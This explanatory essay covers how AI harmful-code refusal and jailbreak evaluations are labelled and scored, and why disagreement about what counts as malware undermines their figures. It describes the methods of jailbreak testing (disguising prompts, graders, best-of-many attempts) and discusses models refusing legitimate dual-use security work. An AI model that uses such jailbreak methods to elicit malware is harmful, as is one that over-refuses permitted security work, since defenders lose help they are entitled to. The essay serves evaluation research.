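# Measuring harmful code generation when experts disagree about what is malware

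## What a harmful-code evaluation measures and where its labels come from

A harmful-code evaluation tests whether an AI model will write malicious software, or malware, when asked. Malware includes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and keyloggers, which secretly record what a person types. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, and academic researchers run them to compare models. The result is usually a percentage, such as a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. A jailbreak is a request reworded or disguised to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts scored as having produced the harmful output.

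Neither percentage can be calculated until someone has labelled items as malicious or harmless. The labels may come from antivirus companies, human analysts or other AI systems, and these sources often disagree about the same item. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for the labels that an evaluation treats as correct for scoring, even though whoever assigned them may have got some wrong.

Bad labels matter more now that models can do long pieces of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models helped the company's engineers finish software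 migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Neither finding concerns malware, but a model that can help with programming on that scale can presumably write a whole malicious program where earlier models could write only fragments.

Companies now decide who gets which model partly on these grounds. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which Anthropic says made it possible to release the model to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply. The line is hard to draw because, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) points out, a system that helps a defender analyse malware and patch software could also help an attacker find weaknesses faster. A model that refuses too much denies defenders this help,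 so OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers unnecessary refusals of harmless requests as well as the handling of unsafe ones.

### From a request to a reported rate

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of pre-release testing, describes an evaluation that started with 122 requests. The evaluators had classed 61 as malicious, meaning that the request broke Anthropic's usage policy and the model should refuse it. Examples included requests for help creating malware or software for monitoring people without their consent. The other 61 were sensitive but permitted, such as analysing the output of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points). Several of the permitted requests involved dual-use code, which is useful to both attackers and legitimate users.

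Anthropic put each request to the model ten times, 1,220 runs in all, because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. The model worked as a coding agent, with tools for acting on a computer as well as writing text, and without the extra safeguards that may surround it in the finished product. In each run it either declined or got on with the task, and someone or something then had to record which. That is the work of a judge, an automated grader that is usually a language model or a trained classifier. Anthropic does not explain how it graded this particular test. Averaging over the runs gave these figures:

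| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 90.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
| Dual-use and benign requests assisted | 98.4% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The bottom row is included because a model could refuse 100% of malicious requests by refusing everything. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and assisted with the most permitted ones, so it seems generally more inclined to help.

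With only 61 malicious requests, a single wrong label can noticeably change a model's refusal rate. If the evaluators had mislabeled one legitimate request as malicious, and Mythos 5.1 had correctly answered it all ten times, its measured refusal rate would be about one and a half points too low. The published gap between Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 is 0.4 points, so one disputed label could reverse their order. It would take about four disputed labels to close the 6.7-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

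A jailbreak test adds a step before the request reaches the model. OpenAI, in its system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, describes inserting a known jailbreak into requests from its ordinary tests for disallowed content, then scoring the answers with the same automated policy graders. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this kind of procedure into symbols. A base prompt P is the plain harmful request. A transformation τ turns it into a disguised version, τ(P). The system L returns a response, and a judge J gives that response a 1 if it meets the criteria for success with respect to P, and a 0 otherwise. For n base prompts with one attempt at each:

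attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ)) ; Pᵢ )

If τ leaves the prompt unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary test without a jailbreak.

Alongside J, Chouldechova and colleagues define an "oracle", s, which gives the correct answer under the success criteria. If a company's policy sets the criteria, s is in effect an expert ruling on whether the response breaks that policy. Evaluators generally have only J, which is often a poor substitute, but any conclusion they draw about safety is a conclusion about s. The criteria also have to be relevant to safety, however precise they are. If an undesirable response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", no judge would ever misapply the rule, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

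The attack success rate also depends on whether the evaluator makes one attempt per request or makes many and scores only the most successful. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, allowing ten attempts would raise the rate from 10% to 65%, with the same model and judge.

Somebody decides what is malicious when choosing the requests and again when scoring the output. A refusal rate depends mostly on the choice of requests, because once everyone agrees that the model should decline all of them, the judge only has to recognise a refusal. An attack success rate also requires a decision about the output, because a model can accept a malicious request and return code that is broken or harmless. Such answers are neither refusals nor successes, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate.

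The choice of requests can change the result considerably. The Grok 4.20 model card (xAI, 2026) reports the rate at which the model responds to harmful requests, the inverse of a refusal rate. This rate was 0.00 in chat and at most 0.02 with jailbreaks added, but it was 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for models acting as agents.

Requests also differ in whether they ask for a program or an explanation. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen prompt corpora (published sets of test requests put to models) and found that some label this difference, some leave it implicit, and some mix the two. In an unpublished benchmark of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that models refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but were more willing to write the matching program, even though the program is what an attacker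 can run. The gap within a single model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) points out that two models with opposite habits can get the same refusal rate on a set that mixes requests for code with requests for explanations. One might decline to write malware but answer questions about cryptography, while the other writes the malware and declines the questions. The rate also depends on the mix. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 95% of requests for explanations and 45% of requests for code would score 70% on a set split evenly between them, but 50% on a set that is 90% code.

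### Insecure code is a different question

A model can also produce dangerous code by accident. For example, it may answer a request for an ordinary login page with one that lets intruders in. Young and Moody call testing for such mistakes vulnerability evaluation and complain that other authors routinely confuse it with refusal evaluation.

In a vulnerability evaluation, the requests are routine programming tasks that a model should not refuse. The evaluator checks the resulting code for bugs an attacker could exploit, and may label each one with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaw types. The evaluator does not have to decide whether the user meant harm. A model might refuse every request for malware and still write insecure login pages, so a good score on one kind of evaluation is no evidence about the other. Young and Moody found that a substantial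 fraction of the benchmarks described as "code security" work test for accidental flaws, and they excluded CodeSecEval, SecRepoBench, RealSec-bench and ProSec from their review for that reason.

### Seventy verdicts and no answer

Malware researchers have long relied on the antivirus industry to label files, often through VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service checks submissions with over 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services for web addresses. Each vendor's scanner, called an engine, returns its own verdict and its own name for whatever it detects.

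A VirusTotal report gives the number of engines that flagged a file as malicious, followed by each engine's finding. In the sample file report in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of 60 engines flagged the file. An engine that does not flag a file as malicious may mark it "suspicious" or "undetected", or it may return no verdict because it cannot process that type of file or ran out of time. VirusTotal's list of findings for web addresses includes "clean site", but its list for files has no such entry. The closest is "undetected", which means only that the engine did not detect the file as malicious.

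VirusTotal produces no scanning verdicts of its own and cannot change or remove a vendor's, according to its help page *I am experiencing a false positive*. The engines it runs also differ somewhat from the products that people install at home. According to *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, they are command-line versions and may lack the desktop product's analysis of how a program behaves. VirusTotal says on another help page that vendors very often configure their engines specially for the service, for instance with stronger heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files).

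Researchers who want a single label for a file have to derive it from the engines' verdicts, commonly by setting a threshold for how many engines must flag the file before it is labeled malicious. A file flagged by 44 of 60 engines will pass almost any threshold, but one flagged by only three will be labeled malware in some studies and harmless in others. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found that they combined the verdicts in various ways.

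An evaluator can submit a program that a model has written to a service that scans files with several antivirus engines. Research on these engines applies only by analogy to the other labels in an AI evaluation. Several AI judges grading one answer are in some ways like several engines scanning one file, and may share blind spots as engines do. The analogy is weaker for people who label test requests, because they have no file to inspect and must guess the purpose of a request from a few sentences of English.

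### Counting a labeller's mistakes

To find out how good a cheap source of labels is, researchers check it against reference labels. These come from the best available source, usually human experts, and are open to error themselves. Suppose experts have sorted 100 invented items into 20 malicious and 80 harmless, and suppose for the moment that they are right. An automatic labeller then goes through the same items:

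| | Labelled malicious | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly malicious (16 of 24, or 67%). Recall is the share of malicious items that the labeller flagged (16 of 20, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share of malicious items that the labeller missed (4 of 20, or 20%), so recall and the false negative rate add to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the labeller flagged (8 of 80, or 10%).

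The eight wrongly flagged items are 10% of the harmless items but 33% of the flagged ones, so "the labeller was wrong about 10%" is ambiguous on its own. Precision also depends on the share of items that are malicious. If the same labeller, with the same false positive and false negative rates, labels 1,000 items of which 20 are malicious, it still catches 16 but wrongly flags 98 of the 980 harmless items, and its precision falls from 67% to 14%.

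The same four measures apply to a judge scoring jailbreaks, with "successful" in place of "malicious". A false positive is then a failed attempt that the judge scores as successful.

Anyone classifying code as harmful or benign also has to decide which kind of error to tolerate. Anthropic accepted more false positives from the classifiers that guard Fable 5.1, which still block some benign uses, because the model's greater cyber capabilities seemed to call for a wider safety margin. Someone estimating an attack success rate has no such reason to prefer one kind of error, since false positives and false negatives both distort the estimate.

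### Agreement beyond chance

Often there are no reference labels, and the best researchers can do is have two raters label the same items and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can make the raters look more reliable than they are. If nearly everything in the set is harmless, two raters who label almost everything "harmless" will nearly always agree, whether or not they can recognise malware.

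Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Write pₒ for the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Here are two invented sets of 100 items, each labelled by raters A and B:

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
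|---|---|---|
| Both say malicious | 45 | 1 |
| Only A says malicious | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says malicious | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 89 |
| Raw agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls half the items malicious, so the expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the lopsided set, each rater calls six items malicious and 94 harmless, so it is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, about 0.887. The raters' agreement on the lopsided set exceeds chance by just over one percentage point out of a possible eleven. The individual labels also show little agreement, since A and B flagged eleven items between them but both flagged only one.

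Lopsided sets are common in this field. A set of requests chosen for being malicious is lopsided by design, and a model that refuses nearly everything produces a lopsided set of answers. High raw agreement on either set is not very informative. Kappa also has a weakness, because its value depends on the mix of items and is therefore hard to compare across sets.

For more than two raters, researchers often use a related statistic, Fleiss' kappa. Young and Moody recommend that the makers of a prompt corpus report at least this statistic with a confidence interval. None of the thirteen corpora they reviewed includes a statistic of this kind for its refusal labels.

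## Deciding what counts as malicious code

Two raters may disagree about a program because one overlooked something in the code or because they define "malicious" differently. Both kinds of disagreement lower kappa equally. More evidence can correct an oversight, but security professionals use several definitions of "malicious", and evidence cannot reconcile them.

Suppose a program lets a person at one computer see the screen of another and control its keyboard. A support desk could use it to repair a colleague's laptop, and a thief could use it to empty a bank account. There are at least four ways to decide whether it is malicious:

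- **Behaviour:** what the program does on the computer. The support desk and the thief get the same answer.
- **Intent:** what its author wrote it for.
- **Consent:** whether the people it affects knew about it and agreed.
- **Authority:** who is running it, and whether the system's owner gave them permission.

Consent and authority can come apart. A company may authorise a simulated attack on its own staff, who know nothing about it.

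The tests also need different evidence. An analyst can observe behaviour by running the program on an isolated machine, and can partly judge consent from the program itself, for instance from the notice it shows before installing. Evidence of intent and authority mostly has to come from outside the file, but someone grading code that a model has just written usually has only the code and the request.

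### An official definition and the vendors' criteria

Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* is a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security guidance for federal agencies. It defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program, intending to wipe data, run something destructive or intrusive, or otherwise undermine the secrecy, integrity or availability of what is on the victim's computer. This definition combines a lack of consent ("covertly"), an intent and a list of harmful behaviours. NIST first issued the handbook in 2005, and Route Fifty's *The mutating malware monster demands new defenses* (2013) covers the revision. The definition suits an administrator cleaning up an infected laptop, but it fits awkwardly with code that a model has just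 written, because nobody has yet inserted that code into anything.

NIST's online glossary collects definitions from its publications, and they differ on what makes a program malware. One defines malware as a malicious entity that "successfully infects a host", so a program that has never run would not qualify. Another defines malicious code as any program written intentionally to carry out annoying or harmful actions, so the same program would qualify as soon as it was written. A third covers software "designed and operated by an adversary", so it also matters who operates the program.

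Antivirus vendors publish their own criteria. Microsoft defines malware as code that compromises user security and sorts most of it into fourteen categories, such as ransomware and worms. A lesser class, "unwanted software", denies users choice or control, for example by hiding that it is running or by resisting removal. Microsoft says a third class, potentially unwanted applications, is not malware. This class includes programs that display advertising or offer to install other companies' software.

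These criteria mostly concern behaviour and consent, but some depend on where a program is used or whether other companies detect it. Microsoft classes file-sharing and cryptocurrency-mining programs as potentially unwanted only in its enterprise product, so the same file can be acceptable at home and unwanted at work. It also classes programs as potentially unwanted for "poor industry reputation", meaning that other trusted security companies already detect them, so two engines that agree may not have reached their verdicts independently.

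Vendors also define malware differently. Microsoft lists "hacktools", which can be used to gain unauthorised access to a device, as a type of malware. F-Secure puts hack-tools in its "potentially unwanted" category, alongside adware. The two companies could agree on everything a tool does and still label it differently.

The criteria also change. Michael Johnson of Microsoft's Malware Protection Center described an overhaul that left a smaller, more focused set of criteria for unwanted software, partly because the company did not want to be "the Internet-police". Microsoft now reserves the right to adjust its classifications without notice. A file can therefore gain or lose a label even if neither the file nor what people know about it has changed.

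### Six contested classes

**Adware** displays advertising, often chosen by tracking what the user does online. Whether it is malicious depends on consent, meaning whether users knew what they were installing and can close the advertisements and remove the program. Neither displaying advertisements nor the author's wish to earn money makes a program malicious under any of these definitions. NIST's glossary counts "some forms of adware" as malicious code without specifying which. Some researchers avoid the question by leaving adware out. *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions* (Hurier, Allix and colleagues) reproduces a published recipe for building a malware dataset that drops any app if even one antivirus engine's label for it contains the word "adware".

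**Bundled installers** install a second program along with the one the user wanted. Droppers do too, and Microsoft classes them as malware, so installing something extra is not enough to determine whether an installer is malicious. A dropper's extra program is itself malware. If the extra program is harmless, the classification depends on whether the user consented. Microsoft treats an installer that offers unrelated software as potentially unwanted, and one that installs software without permission as unwanted because it shows a "lack of choice".

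Whether monitoring software counts as malicious depends on whose consent is required. Someone who puts a tracking app on a partner's phone has agreed to the installation, but the partner has not. One of NIST's definitions of spyware is software secretly installed to gather information on people "without their knowledge", so software can meet it even when the installer has agreed. Monitoring that an employer has openly announced would fall outside that definition even if staff objected. Microsoft is stricter. It requires both notice and consent from the user and rules out any option to hide the recording.

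The screen-sharing program described earlier is a **remote-administration tool**. Its purpose is remote control, so that behaviour cannot distinguish a support desk's use from a thief's, although a feature that hides the program from the computer's owner would be a bad sign. The author's intent is not decisive either, because a thief can misuse a tool built for support work. The label must depend on who is in control and whether the owner agreed. The abbreviation "RAT" can stand for either remote-administration tool or remote-access trojan, so a rater who sees it in a test request may not know which the writer meant.

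Security-testing tools imitate attacks, so a behaviour test will flag the ones that do this well. They become malicious when someone uses them without the system owner's authority. Microsoft's definition of a hacktool covers any tool that can be used for unauthorised access, whether or not the owner has authorised its use. That makes sense for a scanner on a home computer, whose owner probably hasn't authorised a penetration test, but the same rule would mislabel most of a professional tester's toolkit.

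Harmless demonstrations include a program that encrypts a folder of dummy files to show a class how ransomware works, and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that only opens the calculator. Neither is malicious when judged by intent, but both could be when judged by behaviour. The exploit arguably meets Microsoft's definition because it uses a flaw to get into the device, and the other program encrypts files as ransomware does. The case for judging by behaviour is stronger when a model has written the code, because whoever receives it can use it on real files.

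### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

American courts have had to consider whether calling a program malicious is a statement of fact. Enigma Software, a competitor of Malwarebytes, sells SpyHunter, which removes malware, and RegHunter, a privacy and optimisation tool. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, Malwarebytes' products did not interfere with Enigma's for eight years. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for potentially unwanted programs, and its products began to quarantine SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2 as unwanted programs and "threats". That December Enigma offered customers an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software, and Malwarebytes began blocking Enigma's websites as "malicious".

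Malwarebytes said it had flagged the programs as scareware, software that uses alarming graphics to present harmless files and browser cookies and convince users that something is wrong. Enigma alleged that the company was retaliating for Enigma's lawsuit against a Malwarebytes affiliate, and sued under the Lanham Act, a federal false advertising law that covers false statements of fact but not opinions. In 2021 the district court dismissed the case because it found that the labels were opinions. The court noted, in a passage Malwarebytes quoted in its press release, that the company had disclosed its criteria and that users could choose to release a program from quarantine.

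In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived most of the case by two votes to one. Judge Richard Clifton reasoned that when a security company calls software "malicious" or a "threat", a reasonable person takes it to mean malware. Citing dictionary definitions, he wrote that "malware" implies someone created the software to gain unauthorised access to a computer "for some nefarious purpose". Evidence can prove or disprove that about a given program. "Potentially unwanted program", by contrast, was too vague to count as a factual claim.

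Clifton drew on an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The court had held that the guide's five-star ratings were opinions, but that its "Medal of Achievement" was a factual claim because a manufacturer qualified by meeting two conditions that anyone could check. Clifton thought the label "malicious" was more like the medal than the star ratings.

Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, thought the terms refer to "a spectrum of digital features" with no verifiable threshold, and that someone has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts. Malwarebytes had eight published criteria, including negative user reviews and "diminishes user experience", and said openly that it also used its judgement. Bumatay's best example was adware, which Clifton's opinion had listed as a form of malware. Adware may slow a computer and expose private data, but it also pays for free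 software, and users have typically agreed to it in the terms and conditions, so people will differ on whether its purpose is nefarious. Bumatay also argued that phrasing a question as yes-or-no does not make it objective, since one could equally say that green either is or is not the best colour.

Bumatay also objected that Malwarebytes had never called Enigma's programs malware. It had applied "malicious" only to the websites, and its user guide said that some items listed as threats were not malicious. Clifton answered that customers had understood the warnings to mean malware, and that the software treated such detections as malware by default.

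The two judges were partly answering different questions. Whether a program meets a given definition can be a matter of fact, as Clifton said, but choosing the definition is a matter of judgement, as Bumatay said. Clifton's own definition is also hard to apply outside a courtroom because it depends on the author's purpose. Litigants can look for evidence of that purpose by demanding internal emails and questioning witnesses, whereas a malware analyst may have only the file.

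The Harvard Law Review's comment on the ruling, also titled *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, criticized both opinions. It expressed concern that the majority's approach would make security companies too cautious about flagging borderline threats, and that the dissent's would extend free-speech protection too far into automated decisions.

On 6 June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss the case again. Tushnet (2024) explains in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* that Malwarebytes argued it had disclosed what it meant by "threat" and "malicious", so reasonable users would not have taken the words to mean malware. Enigma replied that it had received hundreds of complaints, some from users who had taken them to mean malware. The court held that the disclosures did not settle the matter this early in the case. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, predicted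 in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that most security vendors would now never flag a rival's product, even when it deserved to be flagged. If Goldman is right, vendors may return some "undetected" verdicts because they fear a lawsuit.

At this stage the courts had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true and ask only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so none of these rulings decided whether Enigma's products were malicious.

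### How AI developers draw the line

AI developers have to decide about requests, often before any program exists. Anthropic has published the four categories that it trains the classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5 to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, stalkerware, RATs, getting past antivirus software | Block all of it |
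| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow it, apart from accidental blocks |

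Anthropic prohibits everything in the top row without claiming that all of it is malicious. It says that all security capabilities are dual-use and that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited ones, such as techniques for evading detection. It prohibits the capabilities in that row because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, are overtly criminal, or could do a very high degree of harm. Unlike the four tests described earlier, this reasoning concerns a whole type of request and everyone who might make it, so the person asking may be entirely innocent.

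Anthropic applies the authority test to high-risk dual use. It says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot check either from the request, so Fable 5 blocks authorised penetration testers as well as attackers. An evaluator who treated everything the classifiers block as malicious would count a good deal of ordinary security work as malware.

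The boundary can also change as other models improve. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but to let it look for flaws that they can. A high-risk request may therefore become low-risk once other widely available models can find the same flaws.

Anthropic and OpenAI now verify some users' identity and work, which provides evidence of authority that a request alone lacks. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, approved users get one of three tiers of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits and offensive tools. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone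 with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent". The last rule covers only the intent that a user chooses to reveal.

OpenAI has taken the same approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company created GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, after some security partners found that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* adds that such models may come with limits on uses that OpenAI cannot monitor, especially on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who is asking and why. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber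 model*, a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, offers "high compliance" for authorised vulnerability research and is also limited to approved users.

However, even trusted users may not create malware under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which lists "malware creation or deployment" among the behaviour the programme is meant to prevent. This wording is stricter than that of Anthropic's Red Team tier, which permits "offensive tool development", but the two rules may differ less in practice. If a tester builds a remote-control program for an authorised exercise, OpenAI's rule forbids it only if a program with an honest purpose can count as malware, and the rule does not settle that.

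The correct response to a request can therefore depend on the developer, the date and the user's account as well as the request's wording. Fable 5 should refuse an ordinary user's request to develop an exploit, while Mythos may comply with the same request from a member of an approved red team. An evaluator testing whether a model follows its developer's policy can label the requests by that policy. Comparing models from different developers requires a single definition of malicious code, and the field has not agreed on one. Young and Moody found that some of their thirteen prompt corpora had no formal scheme of malware categories, while others had as many as thirteen categories. They needed 22 categories to cover all the corpora.

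### Disagreements about facts and disagreements about definitions

When two raters give different verdicts, it helps to ask what could change either one's mind:

| What the raters disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether a program sends the user's files to an outside server | Running it in isolation and recording its traffic |
| Whether the user saw a notice before it was installed | Running the installer |
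| Whether a tester had permission to attack a network | The contract with the network's owner |
| Whether a sentence deep in the terms and conditions counts as consent | A rule about consent |
| Whether a hacking tool is malware if nobody has misused it | A rule about dual-use tools |

Only the top three disagreements are factual. The bottom two would remain even if both raters knew everything about the program, so better analysts or more engines would not resolve them. A label chosen by majority vote would reflect which definition more of the voters used.

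An anonymous user's purpose is a fact, but nobody in an evaluation can learn it because it is not in the request. Prompt corpora largely avoid this problem by stating the purpose. Young and Moody, for example, describe their prompts as skewed towards requests for working code with explicit malicious intent. Stating the purpose makes the labels easier to agree on, but it also makes the test less informative about real misuse, since an attacker has no need to mention it.

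Evaluators can distinguish the two kinds of disagreement by having raters record the facts about each item before giving a verdict. Raters would note what the code does or would do, whether the affected people agreed to it, and any purpose or permission stated in the request. If raters disagree on these facts, they need more evidence or a closer look. If they agree on all of them but still reach different verdicts, they are using different definitions, and the evaluator has to choose one or report results under both.

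The definition of malicious code can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 80 of 100 requests ask for ransomware or similar code, and 20 ask for penetration-testing tools without saying who will use them. Model A refuses the 80 and helps with the 20, while model B refuses everything. If the evaluator counts all 100 as malicious, A's refusal rate is 80% and B's is 100%, so B looks safer. If the evaluator counts the 20 as legitimate, both models refuse every malicious request, but B also refuses every legitimate one, so A looks better.

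## Building and labelling the set of test requests

After defining malicious code, an evaluator needs a set of requests that fit the definition. Many researchers reuse a published prompt corpus rather than collect their own. In doing so, they adopt its makers' decisions about which requests a model should refuse, and often cannot tell how reliable those decisions were.

### Thirteen corpora

For their May 2026 review, Young and Moody searched databases and reference lists for corpora for testing whether coding models refuse to write malicious software. They included thirteen, released between July 2023 and October 2025. They learned of ASTRA only because its lead author emailed them after the search ended, so the search may well have missed others.

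| Corpus | Year | Test requests | How its makers built it | Malware categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2023 | 520 | Wrote them by hand | No formal scheme |
| CyberSecEval | 2023–24 | 1,000 in the first of three releases | Templates and AI-written text | 10 in the first release |
| RMCBench | 2024 | 473 | AI summaries of GitHub code, edited by hand, and samples of the code itself | 11 |
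| RedCode | 2024 | 160 for harmful software, 4,050 for risky actions | Wrote them by hand | 8 malware families |
| MCGTest | 2024 | 406 | GitHub code and real examples of AI-written malware | Carried over from the sources |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100, about 10 on malware | New items and items from older corpora | 1 of 10 policy areas |
| CySecBench | 2025 | 12,662 | AI models wrote and filtered them | 10 attack types |
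| MalwareBench | 2025 | 3,520 | 320 handwritten requests, 11 jailbreak methods | 29 |
| CIRCLE | 2025 | 1,260 | Wrote them by hand | 3 |
| MOCHA | 2025 | 10,852 | AI models expanded 387 phrases | 13 |
| ASTRA | 2025 | 1,995 | AI agents working from a map of security concepts | 41 techniques |
| Scam2Prompt | 2025 | 1,559 | An AI agent working from known scam websites | No formal scheme |
| JAWS-Bench | 2025 | 464 | RMCBench requests and unfinished malicious programs | No formal scheme |

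The corpora range from 100 to 12,662 items, but a large corpus may not contain many independent requests. MalwareBench disguises each of 320 requests in eleven ways, so one wrong label among the 320 becomes eleven. Mistakes can also spread between corpora that share items. JAWS-Bench takes 182 of its 464 items from RMCBench, and JailbreakBench reuses some of AdvBench.

How a test set is built also determines who decides that a request is malicious. The researchers who built AdvBench decided this themselves. For CySecBench, AI models did nearly all the work. One listed 657 malicious terms, another wrote requests around them, and two more filtered and reworded the results.

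The corpora also categorize requests differently. MOCHA sorts them by kind of malware and CySecBench by type of attack, while CIRCLE covers only code that uses up a computer's processor, memory or disk space. Young and Moody had to merge MOCHA's separate categories for remote-access trojans, backdoors and other trojans to make their combined scheme of 22 categories. RMCBench and MOCHA both include adware, so a model that followed Microsoft's definition, which classes most adware as unwanted software rather than malware, would lose marks on both for agreeing to write it. Some threats hardly appear. By Young and Moody's rough count, ASTRA was the first corpus with a category for malicious firmware (the software built into devices), and it has only about 50 such requests.

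None of the thirteen corpora has a Fleiss-type kappa for its refusal labels. Young and Moody found that some makers instead relied on their own judgement, some on the source of the material, and others on automated graders. JailbreakBench and MalwareBench have human labels, but people made them to check the grading of models' answers, so they do not help decide whether a request belongs in the corpus.

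### Why headline refusal rates are not comparable

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reported that eleven models refused an average of 28.71% of requests. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MalwareBench, reported that 29 models refused 60.93% of requests, falling to 39.92% when the requests came with jailbreaks. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested, so neither result shows what models refuse today. Together, they show how much an overall refusal rate depends on the choice of requests.

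Chen and colleagues started from 392 GitHub repositories that turned up in searches for "malware" and "malicious code". They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did, then removed irrelevant summaries and duplicates by hand. They also drew up a list of 83 openly malicious words, such as "virus" and "attack", and sorted the requests by whether they contained one. Other requests supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The average refusal rate varied widely by type:

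| Type of request | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a program, with an openly malicious word | 80 | 60.80% |
| Describes a program, without such a word | 102 | 28.43% |
| As above, inside a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% |
| Complete this malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translate this malicious code | 91 | 7.29% |
| All requests | 473 | 28.71% |

The headline figure is the average of the five rates above it, weighted by the number of requests of each type. With a different mix of requests, the same answers from the same models could have produced a figure anywhere from 7% to 61%. Chen and colleagues did not base their mix on real misuse. For instance, they chose 100 jailbreak requests to keep that group about as large as the other two groups of written descriptions.

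MalwareBench's 60.93% is for requests without jailbreaks and nearly equals the 60.80% in the top row. This may be a coincidence, because the two teams tested different models and graded the answers differently. But the 32-point gap between the two studies' headline figures is not evidence that the later study's models were safer.

The word "jailbreak" also covers very different methods. In MalwareBench, jailbreaks cut the refusal rate by 21 percentage points. In RMCBench, models refused requests inside a jailbreak template more often than requests of the same kind without one (36.18% against 28.43%). Chen and colleagues took the RMCBench templates from a well-known public website, so some models may have learned to recognise them.

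The fall from 60.80% to 28.43% when the openly malicious words were missing may have happened because the models relied on those words and failed to recognise the same behaviour in a plain description, or because some of the plain descriptions were ambiguous. For example, a program that sends a network as much traffic as it can handle could be an attack or an authorised load test. If the request does not say which, a model that helps has not obviously made a mistake. Chen and colleagues counted every request as one that a model should refuse, so their figures cannot separate the two explanations.

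Even within one corpus, the refusal rate depends on who grades the answers. Across 29 models, Li and colleagues report averages of 45.05%, 63.20% and 40.68% from three AI graders. They also report that, with jailbreaks, code-generation models refused 51.50% of requests and general models 41.47%. The overall rate they give is 39.92%, which is lower than both, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong or measure something else.

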